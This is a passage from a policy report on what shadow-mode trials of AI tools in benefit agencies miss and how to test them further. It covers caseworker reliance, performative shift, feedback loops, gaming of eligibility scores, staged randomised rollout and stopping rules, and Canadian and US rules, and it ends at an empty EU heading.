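Caseworkers can also under-rely on a tool to the point of ignoring it. J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* summarises a 2005 experiment with 35,390 jobseekers. Employment offices gave a randomly chosen half of their caseworkers a statistical system that recommended training and job programmes. These caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the system. Lechner, one of the researchers, concluded that they would need stronger incentives to comply. If caseworkers ignore a system completely, their error rate stays at 12 percent, however well the AI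 performed in shadow mode.

The chatbot behind the Los Angeles experiment had a milder version of this problem. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a separate 14-week pilot in everyday work. About 65 percent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time. In the experiment, by contrast, a suggestion appeared with every question.

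### The Colorado unemployment trial

In the Colorado trial, caseworkers could use an AI tool that drafted follow-up questions. The trial ran in a sandbox on past unemployment claims, so it measured the quality of the questions rather than the decisions that would have followed.

Magesh and colleagues assigned each of the 200 claims, all from people who had quit their jobs, to four of the eight caseworkers, two with the tool and two without. The caseworkers produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 blind comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim.

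| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone and the questions originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% |
| Unaided caseworkers in the trial and the questions originally sent | 105 | Trial caseworkers 56%, original 26% |
| Caseworkers with the tool and without it | 750 | No clear difference |
| Caseworkers with the tool and the model alone | 202 | Strongly for the caseworkers with the tool |

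The tool did not save time either. Caseworkers who used it finished a draft 4 seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They also asked slightly more questions, 4.3 per questionnaire instead of 3.8, which means a little more work for the people answering.

All eight caseworkers nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey and a comparison with old files would have had good reasons to buy the tool, even though it made no measurable difference to its staff's work.

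The trial's caseworkers may have outdone the original questions because of experience, less time pressure or the knowledge that researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). All three may have contributed, and the trial can't separate them. Managers had helped choose the participants, and the test software gathered the details of each claim on one screen. The model beat the original questions by 23 percentage points, but the unaided caseworkers beat them by 30, which only the concurrent control could reveal. The model's lead is also uncertain, because a result at least this strong would turn up about one time in ten even if reviewers had no real preference.

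The trial may also have underestimated how much the tool could help in a busy office. Magesh and colleagues expect it to help most when claims surge and agencies hire many inexperienced people. Two of the caseworkers said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Without it, these two had written weaker drafts than their colleagues, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. This fits the prediction, but two people are too few to establish it.

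A backlog could also make caseworkers less careful with the tool. In the trial, they used the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it, and their edits improved it. Magesh and colleagues therefore found no evidence of automation bias or under-reliance. But De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that found time pressure can make people rely too heavily on a system, so caseworkers with many claims waiting would probably send more drafts without reading them.

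Caseworkers in a shadow-mode trial decide real claims at their normal pace, so the trial gives a more realistic baseline for unaided work than a sandbox trial does. However, it has no group that works with the AI.

### Evidence from live decisions

A randomised live trial can provide both groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. In the rest, the recommendation was hidden from the judge, much as in a shadow trial.

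The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70 percent of cases when the recommendations were hidden and about 75 percent when they were visible. Seeing them therefore removed less than a fifth of the disagreements, and the judge's error rate did not change. Always following the recommendations would have produced worse results than the judge's own decisions, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released, so the judge's reluctance to follow them was, on the whole, justified. The experiment included only one judge, and another might have followed the recommendations more often.

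In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a larger trial in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of entering foster care within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see the scores only for randomly chosen households. They noted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

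The researchers then followed the children through hospital records. Children whose scores the teams could see had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with injuries, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which just meets that standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or the county removed them from their homes. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is encouraging but not conclusive.

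The scores seem to have helped by changing which children the teams investigated. The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the scores, and, surprisingly, seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the scores, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the scores, although that difference is statistically weaker.

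Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised a family's long history and left the team more time for the new allegation, which the model had no data on. Notes from the meetings support this. Teams with access to the scores more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

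A shadow trial could not have forecast this. An analyst who assumed that teams would follow the scores would have predicted more investigations of high-scoring children, which did not happen. The range of 1.2 to 20.8 percent in the opening example has the same weakness, because it holds only if caseworkers choose either their own answer or the AI's. If seeing the output changes how they read the file, they may correct a mistake that they and the AI would each have made alone, or make a new one.

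The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children would have done no better on average than when teams decided with the scores. The difference was too small to be statistically clear, so the evidence that teams with scores protect children's health better than the model alone is weaker than the evidence that they do better than unaided teams. The evidence against using the model alone is stronger on fairness, because it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams did.

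The child-protection teams knew they had information that the model lacked. In benefit decisions, when an eligibility model reads the whole claim file, the caseworker has little to add except what they might learn by phoning the claimant, so an agency may not see the same gains.

### How reliance changes with use

Caseworkers may respond differently to the five-hundredth output than to the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They divide the effect of a tool into parts:

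| Effect | Comparison | Invented example: error rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the tool and no use at all | 9% and 12% | −3 points |
| Habituation | Long use and first use | 11% and 9% | +2 points |
| Global | Long use and no use at all | 11% and 12% | −1 point |
| Skilling | Tool withdrawn after long use and no use at all | 14% and 12% | +2 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a two-week pilot would measure a fall of 3 points, of which only 1 would last. The fall could instead grow over time if caseworkers learned from experience which outputs to trust.

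Having the same caseworkers work both with and without the tool can also distort a trial's control group, because habits they pick up from the tool may carry over into their unaided work. The Colorado caseworkers changed conditions every week, so if the tool taught them to ask better questions, the trial would have underestimated its benefit. To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly choosing the dates on which people gain and lose access, with some people never having it and others having it throughout.

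The skilling effect matters whenever the system is down and when the agency wants to replace it. A shadow trial of the new model has to compare it with caseworkers who decide without its output. After several years with the old tool, caseworkers may decide worse without it than they did in the first trial. The new model would then look better than the old one did, even if it were no more accurate.

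## How do claimants and case data change once the outputs are acted on?

Even if caseworkers used the AI exactly as intended, the claims they receive could change. An honest claimant who goes through a needless fraud investigation may not apply again, and a dishonest one may learn what the system flags. A shadow-mode trial can't reveal either effect, because its outputs are hidden and can't affect anyone.

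### Ordinary drift and performative shift

Claims change for many reasons unrelated to AI. A recession brings in people who have never claimed before, and a new rule on part-time work changes which claims are correct. These changes affect a model in shadow mode as much as a live one, so a shadow trial can measure them if it runs long enough. A 12-month trial would cover seasonal layoffs, for example, but not a recession that began in the fourteenth month.

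Performative shift is a change in cases or outcomes caused by acting on a model's outputs. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. If a model flags claims that arrive without payslips, claimants may start attaching payslips, and missing ones will no longer help to identify incorrect claims.

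Suppose a model's precision is 40 percent in a shadow trial and 25 percent after six months of live use. Ordinary drift and performative shift may both have contributed. If the agency had kept the outputs hidden in some comparable offices, and precision there had fallen to 35 percent, it could attribute 5 points to drift and 10 to performative shift. The split would be rough, because claimants in those offices might hear from friends elsewhere what triggers a flag, and the comparison would then understate the performative shift.

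### The gap between shadow and live error

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when somebody acts on a model θ. A distribution here means how common each kind of case is, including its true answer. Let D be the distribution while no model is in force, and let the loss ℓ(Z; θ) be the penalty for how model θ handles case Z, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then:

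- shadow loss = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases drawn from D
- live loss = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases drawn from D(θ)

The model is the same in both lines, and only the cases differ. A mathematical result that Perdomo and colleagues use in their proofs limits how far apart the two averages can be:

|live loss − shadow loss| ≤ L × W(D, D(θ))

W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions were piles of earth, W would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) describes it as the work required by the best transport plan. L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. The limit follows from matching every shadow case with a live case so that the average distance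 between paired cases is as small as possible. The losses in each pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two cases, and averaging over all pairs gives the formula.

The agency has to choose the unit for measuring changes in claims. To count errors, it can treat any change in a claim, large or small, as one unit. L is then 1, and W is the smallest share of claims that would have to change to turn one caseload into the other. If at most 3 percent of claims change, the error rate can change by at most 3 percentage points.

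Suppose a fraud model flags 600 of 1,000 incorrect claims and 900 of 9,000 correct ones. Half of the 600 people then learn to avoid the flag. The model now catches only 300 incorrect claims, so detection falls from 60 to 30 percent, and precision falls from 40 percent (600 of 1,500 flags) to 25 percent (300 of 1,200). The overall error rate rises from 13 to 16 percent, the largest increase the formula allows when 300 of 10,000 claims change. An agency that tracked only the overall error rate could easily dismiss this 3-point rise and miss that detection had halved.

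If the agency instead counts each missed claim as ten times as bad as a false flag (L = 10), the average loss per claim rises from 0.49 to 0.79. The increase is again exactly L × W (10 × 0.03).

A shadow trial provides no data on D(θ), so the agency has to guess W, which limits the formula's practical use. Perdomo and colleagues' main assumption, that a small change in a model produces only a small change in the data, does not provide W either, because it compares one live model with another. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that their framework does not consider the case without deployment, so the effect of deploying at all needs a separate definition. When an agency moves from a shadow trial to live use, the cases may change a great deal even if the model stays the same.

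### Evasion, deterrence and people who give up

Some people may avoid a flag by correcting honest mistakes in how they fill in the form rather than by cheating, and the agency wants those corrections. The next table continues the example with three possible responses to live use.

| | Shadow trial | 300 people learn to avoid the flag | 300 people start claiming correctly | 450 wrongly flagged people stop applying |
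|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Incorrect claims missed | 400 | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Correct claims flagged | 900 | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| Detection | 60% | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| Precision | 40% | 25% | 25% | 57% |

The model flags 1,200 claims, 300 of them correctly, whether claimants respond to it by hiding errors or by correcting them. Investigators who check only flagged claims therefore can't tell which has happened. Random checks of unflagged claims would show the difference. About 8 percent of unflagged claims would be incorrect if claimants were hiding errors and 4.5 percent if they were correcting them, so a sample of 400 would contain about 32 incorrect claims in the first case and 18 in the second.

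The last column is the most misleading. Half of the people the model wrongly flagged, 450 eligible claimants, don't apply the following year, perhaps because the investigation frightened them or they lost their flat during the delay. The model's precision rises from 40 to 57 percent because they are missing from the data. They were not denied benefits, so they don't appear among the wrongful denials or the appeals. An agency would have to look outside its own claim files to find them, for instance by using tax or survey data to estimate how many eligible people are not claiming.

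### Workload and appeals

In the shadow trial, only the experts who checked a sample of the 1,500 flags had to work on them. In live use, somebody has to investigate every flag. If an investigation takes three hours, the office needs 4,500 hours. If it has only 3,000, it must either cut each investigation to two hours or leave 500 claimants waiting. Hurried investigators will probably confirm more false flags than the trial's experts did.

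Appeals can add to the delay. An appeals office that clears 100 cases a week and receives 95 can keep up, but ten more appeals a week would create a backlog that grows by five cases a week, or 260 a year. Some waiting claimants may send their documents twice or file a second claim. The model then processes these repeat submissions, which were rare during the trial, as new cases.

Hospitals have had similar trouble with alerts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system issued alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients and still missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. So many alerts can make staff pay less attention to each one. Liu and colleagues argue that deploying a predictive system amounts to changing policy,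 and that the system's effects depend on staff, resources and procedures as well as accuracy.

### When flagged cases become training data

Once a model decides which claims to investigate, it also influences which answers the agency learns. Those answers may then train the next version.

Suppose an agency receives 5,000 claims from each of two towns, and 500 in each are incorrect. Its model slightly overestimates the risk in the first town, so the agency investigates 600 claims from there and 400 from the second. Investigators find that 40 percent of these claims are incorrect in each town, or 240 in the first and 160 in the second. If the agency treats every uninvestigated claim as correct, its records show an error rate of 4.8 percent in the first town and 3.2 percent in the second, although the true rate is 10 percent in both.

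A model trained on these records would rate the first town as one and a half times as risky as the second. If the agency divides next year's investigations in proportion to recorded risk, it will again investigate 600 claims in the first town and 400 in the second, and the new records will appear to confirm the old ones. If it investigates only where recorded risk is highest, all 1,000 investigations will go to the first town, and the new records will show no incorrect claims in the second.

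Among investigated claims, both towns have the same 40 percent rate, but an analyst can't make that comparison once investigations stop in the second town. Investigating randomly selected claims in both towns would continue to provide some information about each.

A shadow model can't start this feedback loop, because caseworkers still choose which claims to investigate. Caseworkers have habits too, but a dozen of them with different hunches will probably investigate a wider mix of claims than a single model would. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its staff's past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports warns that the model may have learned any tendency they had to label non-Dutch applicants wrongly. The cause of Smart Check's poor live results remains uncertain, but the feedback loop is an unlikely one because the pilot lasted only three months.

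Agencies often respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function has a suitable shape; otherwise, it may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records and let applicants adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change.

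A stable model can still be a poor one, because stability means only that retraining on the data the model produces yields the same model. In the two towns, the same wrong 600–400 split recurs every year. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest average loss on the cases that the model brings about.

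### What happened when people learned the rule

Colombia's experience shows how much people can distort benefit data when they know the formula and have an interest in the result. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines a poverty score that ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. Municipal staff visited homes and recorded answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances, and a computer program calculated the score from them. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance.

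The data cover about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the first years, Camacho and Conover found no clear jump in the number of people at the cutoff. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the jump grew until 2003. Separate household surveys, in which nobody could gain from a low score, showed no such jump, so the economy probably did not cause it.

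The researchers also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers produced identical results on all four parts of the score. They found about 415,000 people in places where such matches were unusually common. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions.

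The 415,000 figure depends on where the researchers drew the line for "unusually common". They also had no randomly chosen municipalities where officials didn't receive the formula, so other changes in 1997 and 1998 could have contributed. But the jump is exactly at the cutoff, which is hard to explain without manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation cost the equivalent of 7 percent of the country's health and social security budget.

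Officials, rather than claimants, seem to have done most of the manipulation that Camacho and Conover documented. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes. An agency that asks only how claimants might game a model could overlook manipulation by employers, advisers and its own staff.

Short pilots can also miss delayed changes. The score had been in use for about three years before the jump appeared, so even a live pilot in 1995 would have missed it. Performative prediction theory has difficulty with this delay too. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, explains that the basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. Colombia used the same formula before and after 1997, but more people knew it afterwards.

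The best experimental evidence comes from Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated lenders that set credit limits from such data. It paid a flat amount in some weeks and rewarded one behaviour, such as sending texts, in others, to measure how easily people changed that behaviour. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called in those hours by only 0.5.

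The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule to predict traits such as income. The standard rule used whatever predicted best in the ordinary data. The robust rule gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change. For example, the standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some, chosen at random, saw the exact rule and a calculator showing what they would earn.

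The 2020 version of the study reports the typical error in dollars, averaged over income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no reward for a high score | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The first row resembles a shadow trial because the app recorded behaviour but nobody gained from the predictions. The standard rule did slightly better there. Once people knew the rule and had money at stake, the standard rule's error was a third higher than in the ordinary data and the robust rule did clearly better, so an agency choosing between them on shadow results alone would have picked the worse rule.

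In the 2025 version, the loss from disclosure was 23 percent for the standard rule and 9.3 percent for the robust one, somewhat less than the table implies. The robust rule avoided 59 percent of the loss, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. The rules were weak predictors to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income. Sending extra texts is also legal, unlike lying on a benefit claim, so the percentages do not apply to a benefits office.

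In an August 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues tested whether surveys could replace the expensive experiment. They asked people how they would respond to rewards and built a robust income rule from the answers. Its predicted error under disclosure was $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. Nobody has tried the survey-based rule live, but an agency could ask former claimants similar questions before choosing a model's inputs.

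Neither study measured whether eligible people stopped applying, or how appeals and caseworkers' workloads changed. There is much less evidence on these effects in benefit systems than on gaming.

### Secret rules, low stakes and automated approvals

An agency might argue that its claimants and case data will change little because it keeps the rules secret, the stakes are low, or the system can only approve claims. Each of these conditions helps in some ways.

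The Kenyan results give some support to keeping the rule secret. People who were told to use their phones like high earners, but were not told how the app's rule worked, made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts a week. Both changes went in the wrong direction and were small enough to be due to chance. Under secrecy, the standard rule's average error rose from $3.70 to $4.00, but its error for income alone fell, so the experiment shows no consistent loss of accuracy.

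A secret decision rule may not stay secret, however. Björkegren and colleagues recount a case in which a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the pattern, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Agencies also have to explain refusals, and European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Advisers who see hundreds of explanations could piece together much of a rule.

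Secrecy also doesn't prevent the other ways that acting on the outputs changes claimants' behavior and the case data. People can give up their claims after a needless investigation even if they don't know why the model flagged them. Flags also take up investigators' time, and the results of investigations still enter the training data.

How much low stakes help depends on how hard the data are to change. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, a person changes a behaviour by an amount equal to the reward for it divided by the difficulty of changing it. Halving the reward therefore halves the response, but if the answer is also ten times easier to change, the response is five times larger than before. In Kenya, average payments of about $3 a week were enough to make the standard rule perform worse. In Indonesia, according to a study they cite, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to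 a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer. A benefits model that relies on employers' wage records should be safer than one that relies on boxes claimants tick themselves, even if the benefit is small.

Automating only approvals removes the risk that the system itself will refuse an eligible person. The 99 percent agreement in Canada's visa checks came from live use, which is some evidence that such a system can stay accurate. But that average could include a late decline, and a forged document that passes the model's check might also pass the caseworker's. Automatic approval also gives people a reason to make their cases look simple, and Colombia's officials and the Kenyan fraudster were both seeking approvals.

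Even accurate automatic approvals change the mix of applications that caseworkers review. Suppose caseworkers used to approve 80 of every 100 applications, and a model now approves the 50 easiest. The caseworkers will approve 30 of the other 50, so their approval rate falls from 80 to 60 percent. They may become more suspicious because they no longer see the easy applications, and a new model trained only on their decisions would have no easy applications to learn from. Canada's blind check reduces both problems because it still gives caseworkers some easy applications.

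## What testing should follow a shadow trial, and what do the rules require?

After a successful shadow trial, an agency still doesn't know how caseworkers will use the outputs, what the system misses among claims nobody checks, or how claimants will respond. It can find out in stages, starting with tests that affect few people and expanding only while the results stay within limits set beforehand.

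| Step | What it can show that a shadow trial cannot | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Show the output to caseworkers on a random part of the claims | Whether decisions improve when caseworkers read it | Effects of long use |
| Let the system act on a small random share of claims | Delays, unanswered letters and appeals that the system causes | Overload and gaming that begin only at full scale |
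| Investigate random unflagged claims | Fraud that neither the model nor the staff noticed | Eligible people who have stopped applying |
| Continue blind re-decisions after launch | A slow decline in accuracy or in caseworkers' attention | Facts missing from the file |

### Showing or hiding the output at random

In the first step, the software processes every claim but shows caseworkers its output for only a randomly chosen half. The other half in effect continues the shadow trial. When experts re-decide a sample from both halves, the agency gets error rates from the same weeks for the AI alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers with the AI.

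The agency should randomly assign households, rather than individual claims, to have the tool's output visible or hidden, as Grimon and Mills did in their child-protection trial. Otherwise, a caseworker could see the output on one partner's claim and apply it to the other's. The agency should also compare all claims with a visible output to all claims with a hidden one, even if caseworkers sometimes ignored the output. Caseworkers may look at it mainly when a claim is difficult, so counting only the claims where they looked would make the tool appear to cause errors.

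### How many claims the comparison needs

Suppose the agency wants to tell an error rate of 6 percent from one of 9 percent. The number of claims needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.0009, or about 1,200 claims in each group.

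| Error rates to tell apart | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6% and 12% | 350 |
| 6% and 9% | 1,200 |
| 6% and 7% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Experts have to re-decide all 2,400 claims in the second row. At two hours each, that is nearly three years of work for one person, so the agency needs to budget for it before the trial starts. The last row, which might apply to false fraud findings, requires far more claims, but experts would have to re-decide only those that ended in a fraud finding.

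These figures assume that the agency randomises individual claims. If it randomises caseworkers instead, habits learned from the tool can't carry over into the comparison group, but each caseworker's claims tend to resemble each other. With 40 claims per caseworker and a correlation of 0.02 between claims decided by the same caseworker, the agency needs 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as many claims, or about 2,100 per group. Grimon and Mills mention that a trial of a similar tool at another child-protection agency could not measure effects on children because of pandemic disruptions and the way it randomised.

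### From a small share of claims to whole offices

After the shadow trial, the system's outputs take effect for perhaps 5 percent of claims, chosen at random, while the rest go through the old process. If the agency receives 10,000 claims a month, the live group reaches 1,200 in about two and a half months. The agency draws its control group from the other claims in the same period.

A 5 percent release can't reveal every problem. An office that would face 4,500 hours of fraud investigations at full scale would have only 225 at this stage, which its staff could easily handle. Few claimants would learn what triggers a flag. The agency therefore needs a further stage in which whole offices switch to the system in random order, with those that haven't switched yet serving as the control. The comparison between offices is less precise, but it is the only one here that can measure whether investigators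 are overloaded or applications drop.

Blind re-decisions, like those in Canada's visa system, and random investigations of unflagged claims should continue after every office has switched to the tool. The experts who re-decide claims should include people who don't use the tool in their own work, because those who do may come to make the same mistakes as the tool.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies, before launch, which results will make the agency pause or withdraw the system. Suppose decisions made with the tool are wrong 6 percent of the time. Experts who re-decide 200 cases a month would expect to find about 12 errors. A rule to pause at 21 or more would cause a false alarm in about 1 percent of months. If the true error rate doubled to 12 percent, the first month's results would trigger the rule about three times in four. A rise to 9 percent would trigger it in only about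 a quarter of months, so the agency should also pool results over several months.

Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the agency compares the live and control groups five times, each time with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the overall risk rises to about 14 percent. Requiring stronger evidence, so that each comparison has a risk of about 1.6 percent, brings the overall risk back to 5 percent. The agency could reasonably use the stricter standard for expanding the system and the looser one for pausing it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than many wrongful denials.

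Some events should stop the system without any calculation, such as a fraud finding that no person reviewed. The rule also has to name somebody outside the project with the authority to switch the system off, so that warnings aren't ignored for months as they were in Michigan. The agency can stop the system only if it still has staff who can process claims the old way. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide*, voluntary advice for American states, recommends setting success measures and a way to roll back the system before expanding it statewide. It also recommends blocking denials while an appeal is active and quickly reinstating people after an error is found.

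### Is it fair to randomise people's benefits?

Critics can object that benefits are legal rights and that two people with identical claims should not get different treatment because of a lottery. Someone who needs money for rent is also hardly free to refuse to take part.

The lottery should decide only which procedure handles a claim, never who is entitled to a benefit. If experts find that a claimant in either group was wrongly refused, the agency has to pay the benefit, even if this spoils the comparison of later outcomes. This answers much of the objection, but a procedure that makes more mistakes still harms the people assigned to it.

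An agency can reduce that harm by letting the system issue only approvals. Claimants in the live group may then get their money sooner, and nobody in the control group waits longer than before. The agency should promise not to reclaim money that the system paid by mistake, unless the claimant lied. But this design provides no evidence about denials.

An agency could test denials too, if an expert checked every proposed denial within a few days, before it took effect. The agency could then count the errors without any claimant losing money. But claimants would never receive the incorrect denials, so the test couldn't show how many would have given up instead of appealing.

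Sometimes an agency can't treat everyone alike. If it can train only three offices a month, drawing lots is as fair a way as any to set the order, and it lets the agency compare trained offices with those still waiting. The Allegheny County team considered a similar comparison, using days when a rent fund runs out. People who apply on those days may differ from other applicants, so the evidence is weaker than that from a lottery.

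A system that fails its shadow trial shouldn't go on to a randomised trial. A common defence of randomised trials, that an untested rollout would expose everyone to the same risk, is persuasive only if the agency would otherwise deploy the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Loop* that the most effective way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it doesn't.

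### What four sets of rules require

None of the main rules in Canada, the United States and the European Union requires a shadow-mode trial.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Shadow-mode trial | Publication of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Most federal departments | Not mentioned | Expert review or a summary, and general information on effectiveness |
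| US budget office memorandum | Federal agencies | Not mentioned, but would count as testing before deployment | Not required |
| US food-stamp regulation | States | Not mentioned; requires a live pilot | Not required; results go to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Permitted as real-world testing, but not required | Not required |

#### Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies only to systems in production, so it doesn't govern a shadow trial itself. Its 2023 version requires departments to develop processes to test data and models for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. Departments must also publish information on the system's effectiveness, but the directive doesn't specify an error rate.

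Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments rate each system's impact from 1 to 4. At level 2 or higher, they must publish an expert review or a plain-language summary before launch, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The expert can be a government employee or a contractor, and the directive doesn't require any cases to be decided again, so a reviewer could approve a system from its documentation alone. The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit.

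#### US federal agencies

The White House budget office, OMB, set the current American rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The rules set extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. OMB presumes that AI used in this way to decide benefit claims, detect fraud or set penalties is high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met the requirements, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet them.

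The rules require testing before deployment that reflects "expected real-world outcomes", and a shadow trial would fit that description well. But an agency without access to a vendor's model or data is allowed to send the system questions and observe its answers instead, so its test could consist of a few hundred invented cases. An agency can also decide, in writing, that a tool isn't high-impact because its output is not a principal basis for decisions. It might decide this about a tool that only summarises files, although a summary that omits a key fact can change the result.

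OMB exempts pilots from the minimum requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. People must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the requirements where practicable. A live pilot may therefore start with less testing than a full deployment, even though it affects real claimants. If confident claimants are more likely to opt in, the agency should draw lots among the volunteers, but the result may not hold for everyone else.

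Agencies must publish summaries of any waivers and of any decisions that a listed use isn't high-impact, but they don't have to publish their test results. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) covers uses in pre-deployment and pilot stages, so a federal shadow trial would presumably appear in the agency's public list of AI uses.

Compliance is also uneven. OMB gave major agencies 90 days to set up an AI governance board. In September 2026, almost a year and a half after the memorandum, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency still needed to set one up and to better classify its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

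#### State food-stamp systems

The memorandum addresses federal agencies, not the state offices that process food-stamp, Medicaid and unemployment claims. For food stamps, a federal regulation, 7 CFR 277.18, sets the conditions for states to receive federal money for computer systems. Before a statewide launch, the state must run the complete system live in a pilot area, usually for at least three months. The state then sends its evaluation of the pilot to the Department of Agriculture, which must approve any wider use.

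This rule is stronger than OMB's in one way, because a federal official sees the results before the system expands. But it doesn't require a control group or a shadow trial before the pilot, so people in the pilot area are harmed by any errors that a shadow trial would have found. It also covers whole eligibility systems, so a state might argue that a small AI add-on doesn't need a new pilot.

#### The European Union

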